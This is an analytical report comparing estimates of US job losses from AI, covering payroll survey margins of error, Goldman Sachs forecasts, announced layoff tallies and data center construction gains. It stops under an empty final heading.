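The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note* gives a margin of error of about 122,000 for the monthly change in payroll employment, at the 90 percent confidence level. If the payroll survey shows a gain of 50,000, the true change probably lies between a loss of 72,000 and a gain of 172,000. The household survey is much less precise. Its margin is about 425,000 for the monthly change in the number of unemployed people, and a monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

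In a single month's payroll figures, Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI's net drag, 11,000 jobs a month, would be well within the margin of error. So would the finance chiefs' estimate of 502,000 jobs a year (about 42,000 a month). Goldman's estimate of 15 million jobs over a decade (125,000 a month) would barely exceed that margin.

Small losses become easier to see as they add up. If the errors in different months are independent, the margin for the total change over *n* months is 122,000 × √*n*, while a steady monthly loss *L* adds up to *L* × *n*. The loss is larger than the margin once

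*n* > (122,000 / *L*)²

| Loss due to AI | Loss per month | Months until it exceeds the payroll survey's margin |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 a month | 11,000 | 123 |
| 502,000 a year | 42,000 | 9 |
| 1.5 million a year | 125,000 | 1 |

The figure of 123 months overstates the survey's weakness, because once a year the bureau corrects its estimates with unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly every employer. The correction has averaged 0.2 percent of employment over the past decade, or about 318,000 jobs. A loss of 11,000 jobs a month comes to 132,000 a year, which is less than the average correction, so the survey could miss it until the correction, but the corrected total would include it.

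The table also assumes that researchers know exactly how many jobs there would be without AI. They have to estimate that number, and job growth varies a great deal for other reasons, so the months in the table are the shortest possible waits.

The household survey would take longer to show losses. A one-month change must reach 650,000 for the survey to detect it, which is more than a full year of losses at the finance chiefs' rate. A loss of 1.5 million would probably be visible within about a year. The survey has also become less reliable, because response rates have fallen and the sample is the same size as in 1981, while the population it represents has grown by 61 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

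When a study of official labor statistics reports "no discernible effect", any effect was too small to separate from chance and from other influences on employment. If a study estimates that zero jobs were lost a month, with a margin of error of 122,000, a loss or a gain of 42,000 fits the data almost as well as zero does. The result therefore can't rule out a loss of that size, but it isn't evidence of one either.

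### The fall of 6,000 jobs in November 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that payroll employment had fallen by 6,000 in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The fall came in a year of AI layoffs, but the payroll total doesn't show whether AI contributed to it.

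With a margin of error of 122,000, the true change was probably between a loss of 128,000 and a gain of 116,000, a range that includes the expected gain of 90,000. The bureau described employment as "essentially unchanged" and found little or no change in any major industry, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026).

Later revisions could also turn the fall into a gain, because the first two estimates for each month rely on incomplete survey returns. The bureau first put September's gain at 29,000 jobs, then raised it to 60,000. According to Gould's *A weakening labor market*, the bureau cut that gain by 57,000 in the November report, leaving 3,000. That cut is more than five times Goldman's monthly figure for AI.

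Averages over a year vary less, but still too much to reveal a loss of 11,000 jobs a month. In the October report, the average monthly gain over the previous 12 months was 48,000. A month later it was 67,000, according to J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026). Most of the increase occurred because October 2025, when government employment fell by 153,000, had dropped out of the 12-month period.

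If AI did eliminate 42,000 jobs in November, employment would have risen by 36,000 without it, and the bureau would probably have called that essentially unchanged too. AI may also have added jobs that month. In an article on the Goldman tally, Lichtenberg reports that specialty contractors on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs, and manufacturers of metal products, computers and electronics added 6,500. An economist at Capital Economics linked this growth to data centers. The payroll total combines any such gains with any losses, so it could be near zero even if AI caused both.

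### What could hide or imitate an effect

CBS News cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for weak hiring in November. Brookings lists other influences that have affected some occupations more than others, including pandemic over-hiring, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers. Each could make AI's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

| Influence | How it could look like AI | How it could hide AI |
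|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Higher rates slow hiring at banks and software companies | Higher rates also slow construction, where few jobs are exposed |
| Over-hiring after the pandemic | Technology companies shrink back to their earlier size | Warehouses that over-hired cut less exposed workers too |
| Immigration | With fewer new workers, total employment grows more slowly | With fewer people looking for work, unemployment stays low |
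| Tariffs | Manufacturers with higher costs cut office staff | Factory layoffs raise unemployment among less exposed workers |
| Revisions | The first estimate is too low | The first estimate is too high |

The hidden effects matter most for the comparison of unemployment rates. Unemployment could have risen by similar amounts among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed because a general slowdown hurt both groups equally, which is SIEPR's interpretation, or because AI hurt office workers about as much as tariffs hurt factory workers.

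Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports that the number of long-tenured workers displaced from durable goods manufacturing rose by 69 percent between the last two supplements, to 447,000. The increase of about 182,000 made up a quarter of the national increase. This makes the workers least exposed to AI a poor stand-in for a normal economy, though it doesn't prove that tariffs were responsible or that AI hurt anyone.

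Unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November even though employers added no jobs, because the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Lower immigration could produce that combination, but so could older workers retiring or people giving up the search for work because AI had taken the jobs they wanted.

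### What the results rule out

The official figures rule out the most extreme claims about current job losses. In November, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed for any reason, so AI cannot have left tens of millions out of work. Many of the 3.2 million who had lost a job or finished a temporary one in October must have done so for reasons unrelated to AI, since people lost jobs in similar numbers long before chatbots existed.

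A current net loss of 1.5 million jobs a year is also very hard to reconcile with the data. Employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November. If AI was removing 125,000 a month, they would have added 192,000 a month without it. It is not clear who would have filled the extra jobs. If 1.5 million unemployed people had taken them, the unemployment rate would be about 3.2 percent, far below any rate the bureau reported in 2026. The workers could have come from outside the labor force, but then AI would have had to keep well over a million people from looking for work with little detectable effect on the exposed occupations.

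The same calculation does not rule out the finance chiefs' estimate. If AI eliminated 42,000 jobs a month, job growth without AI would have been about 109,000 a month, a plausible figure for a moderately healthy economy. Under Goldman's estimate of 11,000 jobs lost a month, growth without AI would have been about 78,000.

Demand for office workers has not collapsed. Professional and business services, an industry group that includes law, accounting and computer services, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that October job openings rose most in finance and professional services. These figures are grouped by industry rather than occupation, so they could hide a change such as law firms hiring more lawyers and fewer paralegals.

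Severe losses in a single occupation are much harder to rule out. If AI eliminated 100,000 customer service jobs in a year, that would be a disaster for many of the people who held them, but it would lower monthly job growth by only about 8,000.

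## Goldman Sachs's figures, from 11,000 jobs a month to 15 million in a decade

Economists at Goldman Sachs estimate that AI is removing about 11,000 jobs a month, too few for the official surveys to detect quickly. They also forecast that it will displace about 15 million workers over a decade. At 11,000 a month, ten years of losses would total about 1.3 million. The estimates are compatible because the first is a net loss at today's level of AI use, while the second is a gross count of people who would have to change jobs as AI spread through the whole economy.

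| Figure | Published | What it counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million jobs | 2023 | Jobs worldwide that are exposed to automation by AI | Exposure scoring |
| 6 to 7% of US workers (range 3 to 14%) | August 2025 | Workers displaced while employers adopt AI | Assumed productivity gain and past job losses |
| 16,000 jobs a month | April 2026 | Net US loss over the previous year | Regression comparing occupations |
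| 11,000 jobs a month | May 2026 | Net US loss in industries that AI affects | Goldman's model of those industries |
| Up to 9% of US workers, or 15 million | June and October 2026 | Workers displaced over about ten years | As in 2025, with a new measure of job loss |
| 208,000 job cuts | December 2026 | Cuts that US companies blamed on AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | Tally of announcements |

The figure of 300 million is the least informative about lost jobs. Goldman repeated it in *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), which also estimates that AI could automate tasks filling 25 percent of US work hours. But the article forecasts that only 6 to 7 percent of US workers will be displaced, so Goldman's economists evidently expect most of the exposed work to change without anyone losing a job.

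### From a productivity gain to 15 million workers

The forecast of 15 million starts with an assumption about productivity. Goldman Sachs economists estimated that widespread adoption of AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years, which would raise output per worker by about 15 percent in total.

Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, then looked at how many people lost their jobs when earlier technologies raised productivity. 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！高盛量化“新技术冲击就业”速度*, gives the fullest account of his October 2026 note. Each 1 percent gain in productivity from new technology raised the share of workers losing their jobs by a total of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, and lowered the hiring rate by about 0.2 points. Briggs scaled these effects up to a 15 percent gain:

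15 × 0.6 = 9 percent of workers displaced

15 × 0.2 = 3 percent lower employment because of slower hiring

With 0.5 instead of 0.6, the displaced share would be 7.5 percent, which is why Briggs writes "up to" 9 percent. Nine percent of a workforce of about 167 million is 15 million people. That total leaves out slower hiring, which would account for about another 5 million jobs.

Briggs got similar results from data on the whole economy and on separate industries, so the historical relationship doesn't depend on a single model. But multiplying by 15 assumes that a large gain displaces workers at the same rate as a small one, and that AI will affect jobs much as earlier technologies did. An AI system that can do many kinds of office work might leave displaced clerks with fewer similar jobs to move to.

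The result also depends on the 15 percent productivity gain. A gain of 5 percent would displace up to 3 percent of workers, and a gain of 30 percent up to 18 percent. Academic studies that Goldman compiled found an average gain of 23 percent where people used generative AI, according to *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (Lichtenberg, 2026). To raise overall productivity by 15 percent, AI would have to bring gains of that size to about two-thirds of all work. In March 2026, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker still found no "meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption at the economy-wide level", Fortune (2026) reported. That is not strong evidence against the forecast, which is for a time when far more employers use AI.

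### Why 6 percent became 9 percent

In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (August 2025), Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong put the displaced share at 6 to 7 percent. They already assumed a 15 percent productivity gain, so the later increase in the estimate doesn't reflect a higher opinion of what AI can do.

Briggs raised the estimate because he changed how he measured job loss. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) explains that the old method used the "stock" of unemployed workers and the new one uses the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. If 100 people lose their jobs at a steady rate over a year and each finds another after six months, only about 50 are unemployed at the end of the year. The flow includes all 100, so it measures displacement better.

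The published numbers don't fully explain the old estimate. In 2025, Briggs and Dong reported that each 1-point productivity gain raised the unemployment rate by 0.3 points, so a 15-point gain would raise it by 4.5 points. The October 2026 range of 0.3 to 0.4 gives a rise of at most 6 points. Briggs and Dong's analysis of more than 800 occupations may account for the rest of the estimate.

They found that the displaced share could be 3 to 14 percent under other assumptions, or roughly 5 million to 23 million workers. The new estimate of 9 percent is well within that range.

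### Displaced workers and lasting unemployment

In a June 2026 Goldman Sachs podcast, Briggs described 15 million workers "having to find new jobs" and expected the economy to create enough jobs for them. He forecast that AI would raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point in any given year. PYMNTS's headline described AI as "eliminating" 15 million jobs, which makes the loss sound permanent.

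Displacing 9 percent of workers over a decade can raise the unemployment rate by less than one percentage point. The rise is roughly the share of workers displaced each year multiplied by the average number of years they spend looking for work.

| Period over which 9% of workers lose their jobs | Rise in unemployment if they search for six months | Rise if they search for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.45 points | 0.9 points |
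| 5 years | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 3 years | 1.5 points | 3 points |

The speed of job losses therefore matters as much as the total. In January 2026, Goldman forecast that 6 to 7 percent of workers would be displaced and that unemployment would rise by about 0.6 percentage points at its peak, or 1 million people, Fortune (2026) reported. Briggs warned in March that the effects would be "much larger" if the losses came early in the decade.

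The calculation assumes that displaced workers find new jobs. Briggs argues that US employers already create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate about 29 million, so creating jobs 5 percent faster would absorb everyone AI displaces. That would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years, which equals the number displaced. In support, he points out that new kinds of work created by technology account for about 85 percent of US job growth over the past 80 years.

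Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, replied on the same podcast that no economic law makes job creation match job destruction. He said that creation had mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, especially for workers without college degrees. He expects a net loss of "less than two to four percent" of jobs within five years. That percentage is smaller than Goldman's, but Acemoglu is more pessimistic about total employment because Briggs expects the net loss to disappear.

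Finding another job doesn't necessarily undo the harm of losing one. Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the official displaced worker supplement to follow people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that they took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. In data going back to 1979, people who lost jobs to earlier technologies had slower earnings growth for years afterward.

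Mei's early results call for some caution. The survey took place in January 2026, so very few people who had lost jobs since 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The group he studied also includes accountants and programmers who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The monthly estimates of 16,000 and 11,000

Goldman economist Elsie Peng estimated the loss of 16,000 jobs a month in a note that Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reported on April 6, 2026. It covers the previous year. Peng separated occupations where AI can replace workers from those where it mainly helps them:

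25,000 jobs lost − 9,000 jobs gained = 16,000 a month

To do this, Peng combined an AI displacement score with an index from International Monetary Fund economists that measures how well AI complements human work. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026) compares customer service representatives with interior designers. Both are exposed to AI, but designers do less structured work and often have to visit the site, so AI is more likely to help them than replace them.

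Peng inferred the job numbers from a regression rather than counting individual losses. The 25,000 is therefore an estimate of how much faster employment would have grown in some occupations without AI. Like the estimates from payroll studies of young workers, it could include losses due to interest rates or over-hiring.

Peng also estimated that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. This fits the job figure, since 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 a year, or about 0.1 percent of the labor force. Morgan Stanley found an effect of at most 0.1 points, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026). But Morgan Stanley also separated jobs by AI exposure, so both banks could have made the same error.

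Goldman published the figure of 11,000 on May 29, 2026, in its regular AI Adoption Tracker. Lichtenberg covered it on June 1 and attributed the fall from 16,000 to hiring for data center construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. That explanation doesn't fit the figures, because 16,000 minus 9,000 is 7,000, not 11,000.

The two figures more likely measure different things. On the June podcast, Briggs said that AI was reducing monthly job growth by 10,000 to 15,000, a figure that came from adding up the effects in industries such as technology, management consulting and graphic design. Zhao reports that in October, Briggs put the shortfall in the most exposed industries at about 10,000 and treated construction hiring as a separate gain that roughly canceled it. If the 11,000 is the same kind of estimate, it covers industries and leaves out construction, whereas Peng's 16,000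 covers occupations. In that case, the lower figure would not be evidence that AI's effect weakened between April and May.

Either figure is small beside ordinary changes in monthly job growth. The Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* (2026) suggests that Goldman's findings may partly explain why job growth keeps disappointing. It cites June's gain of 57,000 jobs, less than half of what economists had expected. The shortfall was therefore more than 57,000 jobs, at least four times the drag at the midpoint of Briggs's range. Forecasters would also have already factored in a drag that had lasted for months.

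### The construction jobs are an estimate too

In Goldman's December tracker, construction employment exposed to data centers is 319,000 above trend, one of the largest job gains anyone has linked to AI. Goldman's economists compare employment in trades such as electrical contracting, heating and cooling, and commercial building with the wider construction trend since 2022. The industry figures include electricians wiring hospitals as well as those wiring data centers, so the 319,000 isn't a count of people building data centers.

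The estimate also depends on the choice of trend. Suppose these trades employ 1 million people and hire nobody, while employment in the rest of construction falls by 5 percent because of high interest rates. If the trades had followed the rest, they would have 950,000 workers, so their employment is 50,000 "above trend". Data centers may be the reason the trades didn't shrink, but the trades added no jobs.

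The estimate has also changed in ways that hiring alone does not easily explain. It fell from 216,000 in March 2026 to 212,000 at the end of May, although Goldman put hiring at roughly 9,000 a month. By December it had risen 107,000 from its May level, about twice what that pace would have produced. Hiring may have sped up, but revisions to the employment data or the trend could also explain part of the rise.

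Goldman's two estimates from May, a loss of 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries and a gain of 9,000 a month in construction, imply a net loss of about 2,000 a month if the 11,000 excludes construction. This comparison is fairer than subtracting the 208,000 announced cuts from the 319,000 construction jobs, which would suggest that AI has added 111,000 jobs. The 208,000 is a tally of announcements, while the 319,000 is a difference from a trend.

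That balance may not last. Lichtenberg cites the American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, which expects the data center boom to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only about 697,000 permanent jobs running the buildings.

### Why Goldman counts more announced cuts than Challenger

Goldman's tally of 208,000 is about 15,000 larger than Challenger's, even though Goldman doesn't start counting until May 2023. Challenger's monthly figures from 2023 through October 2026 total 193,226.

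| Cuts blamed on AI | Goldman Sachs | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 through April 2026 | 136,000 | 120,960 |
| May to October 2026 | 72,000 | 72,266 |
| Total | 208,000 | 193,226 |

The whole difference between Goldman's and Challenger's tallies arose before May 2026, and the two have been almost identical since then. They were already close in April, when Goldman counted about 21,900 cuts and Challenger 21,490.

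Goldman may have included some earlier cuts that Challenger classed as technological updates. Challenger counted 20,219 of those cuts in 2025 alone, more than enough to account for the gap. Goldman's economists also examine what companies say about layoffs on earnings calls (Fortune, 2025), and could have found some that Challenger missed. Neither explanation is confirmed. The close match in recent months suggests that the two tallies now rely on much the same announcements, so Goldman's total isn't independent evidence that Challenger's is right.

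### Ten years at today's pace

At 11,000 a month, job losses over a decade would total 1.32 million, less than a tenth of the 15 million in Goldman's forecast. Goldman's other estimates help explain the gap.

| Basis of the calculation | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Net loss of 11,000 a month for ten years | 1.3 million |
| Loss of 25,000 a month for ten years, before subtracting gains | 3 million |
| AI uses of August 2025, spread across the whole economy | About 4 million |
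| Full adoption and a 15 percent productivity gain | 15 million |

The gross figure is more than double the net one. Even the 25,000 leaves out some displaced workers, because a claims clerk who loses a job to AI and finds another as a claims clerk doesn't change the number of people in that occupation.

The third row comes from Briggs and Dong's 2025 estimate that 2.5 percent of US employment would be at risk if every employer used AI as the early adopters did and cut staff in proportion to the time saved. The rest of the gap depends on AI doing more than it did then and on employers using it far more widely. By December 2026, only 25 percent of US workplaces used AI in any business function, Lichtenberg reports, and many used it for only part of the work it could do.

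Goldman's economists expect companies to keep hiring and firing at low rates in 2027, with AI displacement having a larger effect "in subsequent years", according to Cameron (2026) in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*. If displacement stayed at 25,000 jobs a month through 2027, it would have to average about 143,000 a month over the following eight and a half years to reach 15 million by mid-2036.

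Neil Thompson, another economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects adoption to take much longer than improvements in AI, with large companies automating before small ones. A medical office, for example, can't let AI handle patients' questions until the system has access to private records, and even a system that works may cost more than it saves. If adoption took 20 years instead of ten, the same 15 million displaced workers would average about 62,500 a month.

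### Automation losses come in recessions

Briggs's October note gives another reason not to assume that today's pace will hold. He found that companies have tended to automate work and cut staff when the economy slows (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level.

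Briggs also measured this effect across industries. A 1 percent productivity gain from technology normally raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and by another 0.1 to 0.2 points when the national unemployment rate was rising. If a fifth of the expected 15 percent gain came during a recession, this extra effect would add 0.3 to 0.6 points to unemployment, on top of the rise caused by the recession itself.

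He then examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, including typists, travel agents and bank tellers. Their employment fell by an average of about 25 percent in the five years after the disruption, and photo processors lost nearly 60 percent of their jobs. For every point that the national unemployment rate rose over those five years, employment in these occupations fell by another 4 percent, so a recession that raised unemployment by three points would mean an extra loss of about 12 percent.

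The 25 percent comes from occupations Goldman chose where technology had greatly reduced the need for workers. Goldman treats them as something like an upper limit, not a forecast for every job exposed to AI. The recession pattern also has other possible explanations. Factories lay off machine operators in any recession, and some of those jobs later moved abroad. Four recessions are also a small sample for predicting how companies will use a new technology in the next one.

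In most of the 25 occupations, employment fell more because people left or lost their jobs than because employers hired fewer people. The separation rate, which includes quits, rose in 19 of them by an average of 3.8 points a year. Hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite among young workers in the ADP records, where the decline came from reduced hiring.

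The recession finding could reconcile the two figures. While the economy is growing, a company can use AI to avoid hiring and let people leave on their own, and in a recession it may lay off the workers it no longer needs. In that case, a few years of losing 11,000 jobs a month would be a poor guide to the total over a decade that included a recession. But this explanation makes Goldman's forecast hard to test before the next recession, because a low figure until then could mean either that AI displaces few workers or that the layoffs haven't started. If a recession comes after AI is in wide use and exposed occupations lose no more jobs than they did in earlier recessions, the forecast of 15 million will look much too high.

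## Putting the estimates on a common footing

Goldman's forecast of 15 million displaced workers, the 142,393 announced cuts and the zero in New York can all be accurate because they measure different things. The table lists the main US estimates, and its last column gives the likely error in reading each figure as the number of US jobs lost to AI.

| Estimate | What it counts | Who attributes it to AI | Gross or net | Past or expected | Period | Likely error |
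|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores: 5.5 to 74.1 million | Workers in exposed occupations | Nobody | Neither | Neither | None | Far too high |
| Observed exposure: up to 75% of an occupation | Work that people use Claude for | Nobody | Neither | Past use, not past losses | August and November 2025 | Far too high |
| Announced cuts: 142,393 | Cuts that employers plan | Employers, in public | Gross | Plans, some running to 2030 | 11 months | Could be either |
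| New York layoff notices: 0 | Companies that report a role for technology | Employers, to the state | Gross | Past or scheduled | About 14 months | Too low |
| Finance chiefs: 502,000 | Jobs at existing companies | Executives, in confidence | Net | Expected | 12 months | Could be either |
| Payroll records: 19% | Gap between two groups of young workers | A statistical comparison | Neither | Past | November 2022 to June 2026 | Too high if other causes played a part |
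| Official statistics: no clear effect | Employment and unemployment | A statistical comparison | Net | Past | About three years | Too low |
| Goldman: 11,000 to 16,000 a month | Jobs missing from affected industries or occupations | Goldman's models | Net | Past | Up to a year | Probably too high |
| Goldman: 15 million | Workers who have to find new jobs | Goldman's model | Gross | Expected | Ten years | Too high as a count of lasting losses |

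The last column is a judgment, and a reader could dispute some of it. For the estimate of 16,000 jobs a month, it follows Goldman Sachs's own economists, who write that the true loss has probably been smaller because the estimate doesn't fully include hiring for data center construction or the extra demand for workers from AI-related gains in productivity and income.

### Jobs per year

Four of the figures are losses over a known period, so they convert easily to a yearly rate.

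| Estimate | Original figure | Jobs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's net loss | 11,000 to 16,000 a month | 132,000 to 192,000 |
| Announced cuts blamed on AI | 142,393 in 11 months | About 155,000 |
| Finance chiefs' expected net loss | 502,000 in 12 months | 502,000 |
| Goldman's forecast of displaced workers | 15 million in ten years | 1.5 million |

The largest yearly figure is about 11 times the smallest. Before the conversion, the count of 36.2 million exposed workers was about 250 times the number of announced cuts, and Mouchel and colleagues' highest count, 74.1 million, was about 520 times that number.

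The gap narrows mainly because exposure estimates are excluded from the comparison. Exposure is a stock, the number of people exposed at one moment, so it has no yearly rate. Most of the 36.2 million workers exposed this year will still be exposed next year, in the same jobs. The exposure scores cover no period, so dividing 36.2 million by ten to get 3.6 million a year would be meaningless.

Converting a single month to a yearly rate is also risky. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, which would come to about 463,000 a year, but for only 1,265 in October, which would come to about 15,000.

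The payroll estimate takes more guesswork. The ADP records are consistent with a loss of two to 12 jobs per 100 young workers between November 2022 and June 2026. If people aged 22 to 25 held a tenth of US jobs (slightly more than their share of the ADP sample) and the ADP firms were typical, that loss would be about 90,000 to 530,000 jobs a year. But the gap between more and less exposed young workers was much smaller in the Census Bureau's survey, so even 90,000 could be too high.

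### Figures that match by coincidence

Goldman's figure of 132,000 to 192,000 jobs a year is a net loss, while the 155,000 announced cuts are a gross count of plans. The closeness of the two figures doesn't confirm either one, because there would be no reason to expect them to match even if both were perfectly accurate.

The estimates also differ when they cover the same dates. Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month covers roughly the year to March 2026, or 192,000 jobs in total. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 27,645 in the first three months of 2026, so the announced cuts for Goldman's year come to at most 82,481, less than half of Goldman's total. In May, announced cuts were three and a half times Goldman's estimate of 11,000 a month, and in October they were about a ninth of it.

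Fortune (2026) described the finance chiefs' forecast of 502,000 as a "9x increase" from the about 55,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI in 2025. But the forecast is a net figure that includes attrition, while the 55,000 is a count of announced layoffs, so comparing them doesn't show a ninefold increase. Announced cuts rose about 2.6-fold, from 54,836 in 2025 to 142,393 in the first 11 months of 2026.

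Comparing gross losses with gross losses is fairer. Goldman's figure of 16,000 jobs a month is a net loss, 25,000 jobs lost minus 9,000 gained. The gross loss of 25,000 a month is 300,000 a year. The forecast of 1.5 million a year is five times that, a smaller gap than the net figure gives.

### From exposed workers to blamed layoffs

A worker exposed to AI appears in a count of AI layoffs only if the employer uses AI, the AI takes over work, and the employer responds by cutting jobs. The employer must also make those cuts through layoffs rather than attrition, announce them, and name AI as the reason. Each condition excludes some workers, so the final count is the number of exposed workers multiplied by six fractions, one for each condition.

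The fractions in this example are invented. They cover one year.

| Step | Fraction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in exposed occupations | | 36,000,000 workers |
| Their employers use AI for this kind of work | 0.5 | 18,000,000 workers |
| AI takes over part of the work | 0.1 | Work equal to 1,800,000 full-time jobs |
| Employers respond by cutting jobs | 0.4 | 720,000 jobs |
| They use layoffs instead of attrition | 0.25 | 180,000 layoffs |
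| They announce the layoffs | 0.5 | 90,000 layoffs |
| They blame AI | 0.5 | 45,000 layoffs |

In this example, exposed workers outnumber the layoffs blamed on AI by 800 to one, although nobody has made a mistake. An exposure study would report 36 million. A perfect survey of executives would report 720,000, minus any jobs that AI created at the same companies. Challenger would report 45,000, and New York's form would record even fewer, because many layoffs are too small to require a notice.

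Small changes in the fractions compound quickly. Doubling all six would multiply the result by 2⁶ = 64, to 2.88 million, and halving them all would reduce it to about 700. Both extremes are arithmetically possible, since none of the doubled fractions exceeds 1.

The estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 64. If each of the six fractions were equally likely to be twice or half the assumed value, and the errors were independent, all six would be off in the same direction only 3 percent of the time. The result would be within a factor of four of the original about 78 percent of the time, which is still a wide range, from about 11,000 to 180,000.

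The errors are probably correlated, though. Someone who overestimates what AI can do is likely to set several of the fractions too high. A recession could also move several at once, since Goldman's research suggests that companies automate more and cut more staff when the economy slows. But employers might also blame the economy for layoffs that AI made possible, which would lower the last fraction. This may already be happening on a small scale. Lichtenberg reports that by October, market and economic conditions had overtaken AI as the reason employers cited most for job cuts in 2026, accounting for 130,531 of them.

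We also can't infer much about the earlier steps in the chain from the number of announced layoffs alone. Doubling any two of the six fractions would produce 180,000 layoffs blamed on AI, somewhat more than employers have announced this year. The total would be the same whether we doubled the two fractions that describe AI's effect on work or the two that describe what employers tell the public.

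AI washing adds layoffs that never passed through the earlier steps. If employers announced 90,000 layoffs that AI caused but blamed AI for 140,000, the last fraction would be about 1.6. So the final count isn't necessarily a minimum, even though every earlier step reduces the number.

### How much of the gap is definition

Most of the gap between the largest and smallest figures comes from differences in definition. The count of 36.2 million exposed workers is about 24 times Goldman's forecast of 1.5 million a year, but that difference is not evidence of how many people will lose their jobs. Changing only δ, the weight given to tasks that need additional software, changes the exposure count thirteenfold.

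The same estimate can also be described differently. Lichtenberg points out that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs first spoke of 9 percent of workers being "reallocated to new positions" and later wrote that AI would displace them. A reader could mistake the second description for a gloomier forecast, but both refer to about 15 million people who would need new jobs.

The available data also influence which definition people use. Brookings warns of a "streetlamp bias", in which researchers study what they have data on. This helps explain why layoffs get much more attention than jobs that employers never advertise.

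### Incentives and chance

Employers' incentives affect the last steps of the chain, because a company can exaggerate AI's role to investors and leave it off a state form. But even if employers had blamed AI for every job cut they announced from January to November, the total would be only 692,510. Incentives could therefore explain the whole difference between New York's zero and a modest number of AI layoffs, but not the difference between thousands of layoffs and tens of millions of exposed workers.

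People who write about AI may be biased. The Brookings review points out that researchers and journalists can easily see how AI might affect their own work, which was less true of the factory automation they wrote about a decade ago. This could make their accounts more alarming without changing the numbers.

Chance explains some of the remaining differences. For example, a loss of 502,000 jobs a year is small enough to be compatible with official statistics that show no clear effect.

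But sampling error doesn't fully explain the gap between the finance chiefs' estimate and Goldman's. Both estimates are net, and even the bottom of the finance chiefs' confidence interval, about 262,000 jobs, is higher than Goldman's 192,000. Perhaps the executives expected cuts that their companies then postponed. Goldman's models could also miss losses outside the occupations and industries they treat as exposed to AI. These disagreements are about what is happening now, and better data could settle them.

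A noisy total can also hide a fairly clear difference between industries. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman's economists find weaker payroll growth outside manufacturing, and higher unemployment, in industries that use AI more. They call the relationship statistically significant. This is consistent with finding no effect on total employment, because a difference between industries can be easy to detect even when the national loss is small. The difference could also have causes other than AI.

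### Disagreement about adoption

Forecasters still disagree once the figures are on the same footing. Giella quotes Senator Josh Hawley, who says experts project that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. With a labor force of about 171 million and unemployment at 4 percent, that would mean roughly 10 million to 27 million more unemployed people, or 2 million to 5.5 million a year. The number who lost a job at some point would be higher, because many would have found another.

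Daron Acemoglu forecasts a net loss of "less than two to four percent" of jobs within five years, which would be at most about 640,000 to 1.3 million jobs a year. Briggs forecasts a lasting net loss close to zero because he expects displaced workers to find new jobs. These three forecasts disagree even when they are expressed in the same units.

The estimates are based partly on different assumptions about how quickly employers will adopt AI. Yearly losses depend more on how fast AI use is spreading than on how widespread it already is, because an employer can cut a particular job only once.

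Census Bureau data give some idea of the current pace of AI adoption. Lichtenberg reports that 25 percent of US workplaces use AI and that "another 28.2%" expect to within six months, which would bring the total to 53 percent. But 28.2 percent is more likely to be the expected total. Actual use is 2.3 points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, so they must have predicted about 22.7 percent. A forecast of 53 percent now would be a sudden change.

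On that reading, firms expect AI use to rise by 3.2 percentage points in six months. At that pace, it would take about 12 years for every workplace to use AI. If firms are again underestimating the rise by 2.3 points, it would take about seven years. Goldman's assumption of ten years falls between the two, but this is weak support for it because adoption rarely follows a straight line, and growth has already slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. A workplace also counts as a user whether it has automated a whole department or only uses a chatbot to write its newsletter.

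### Disagreement about demand

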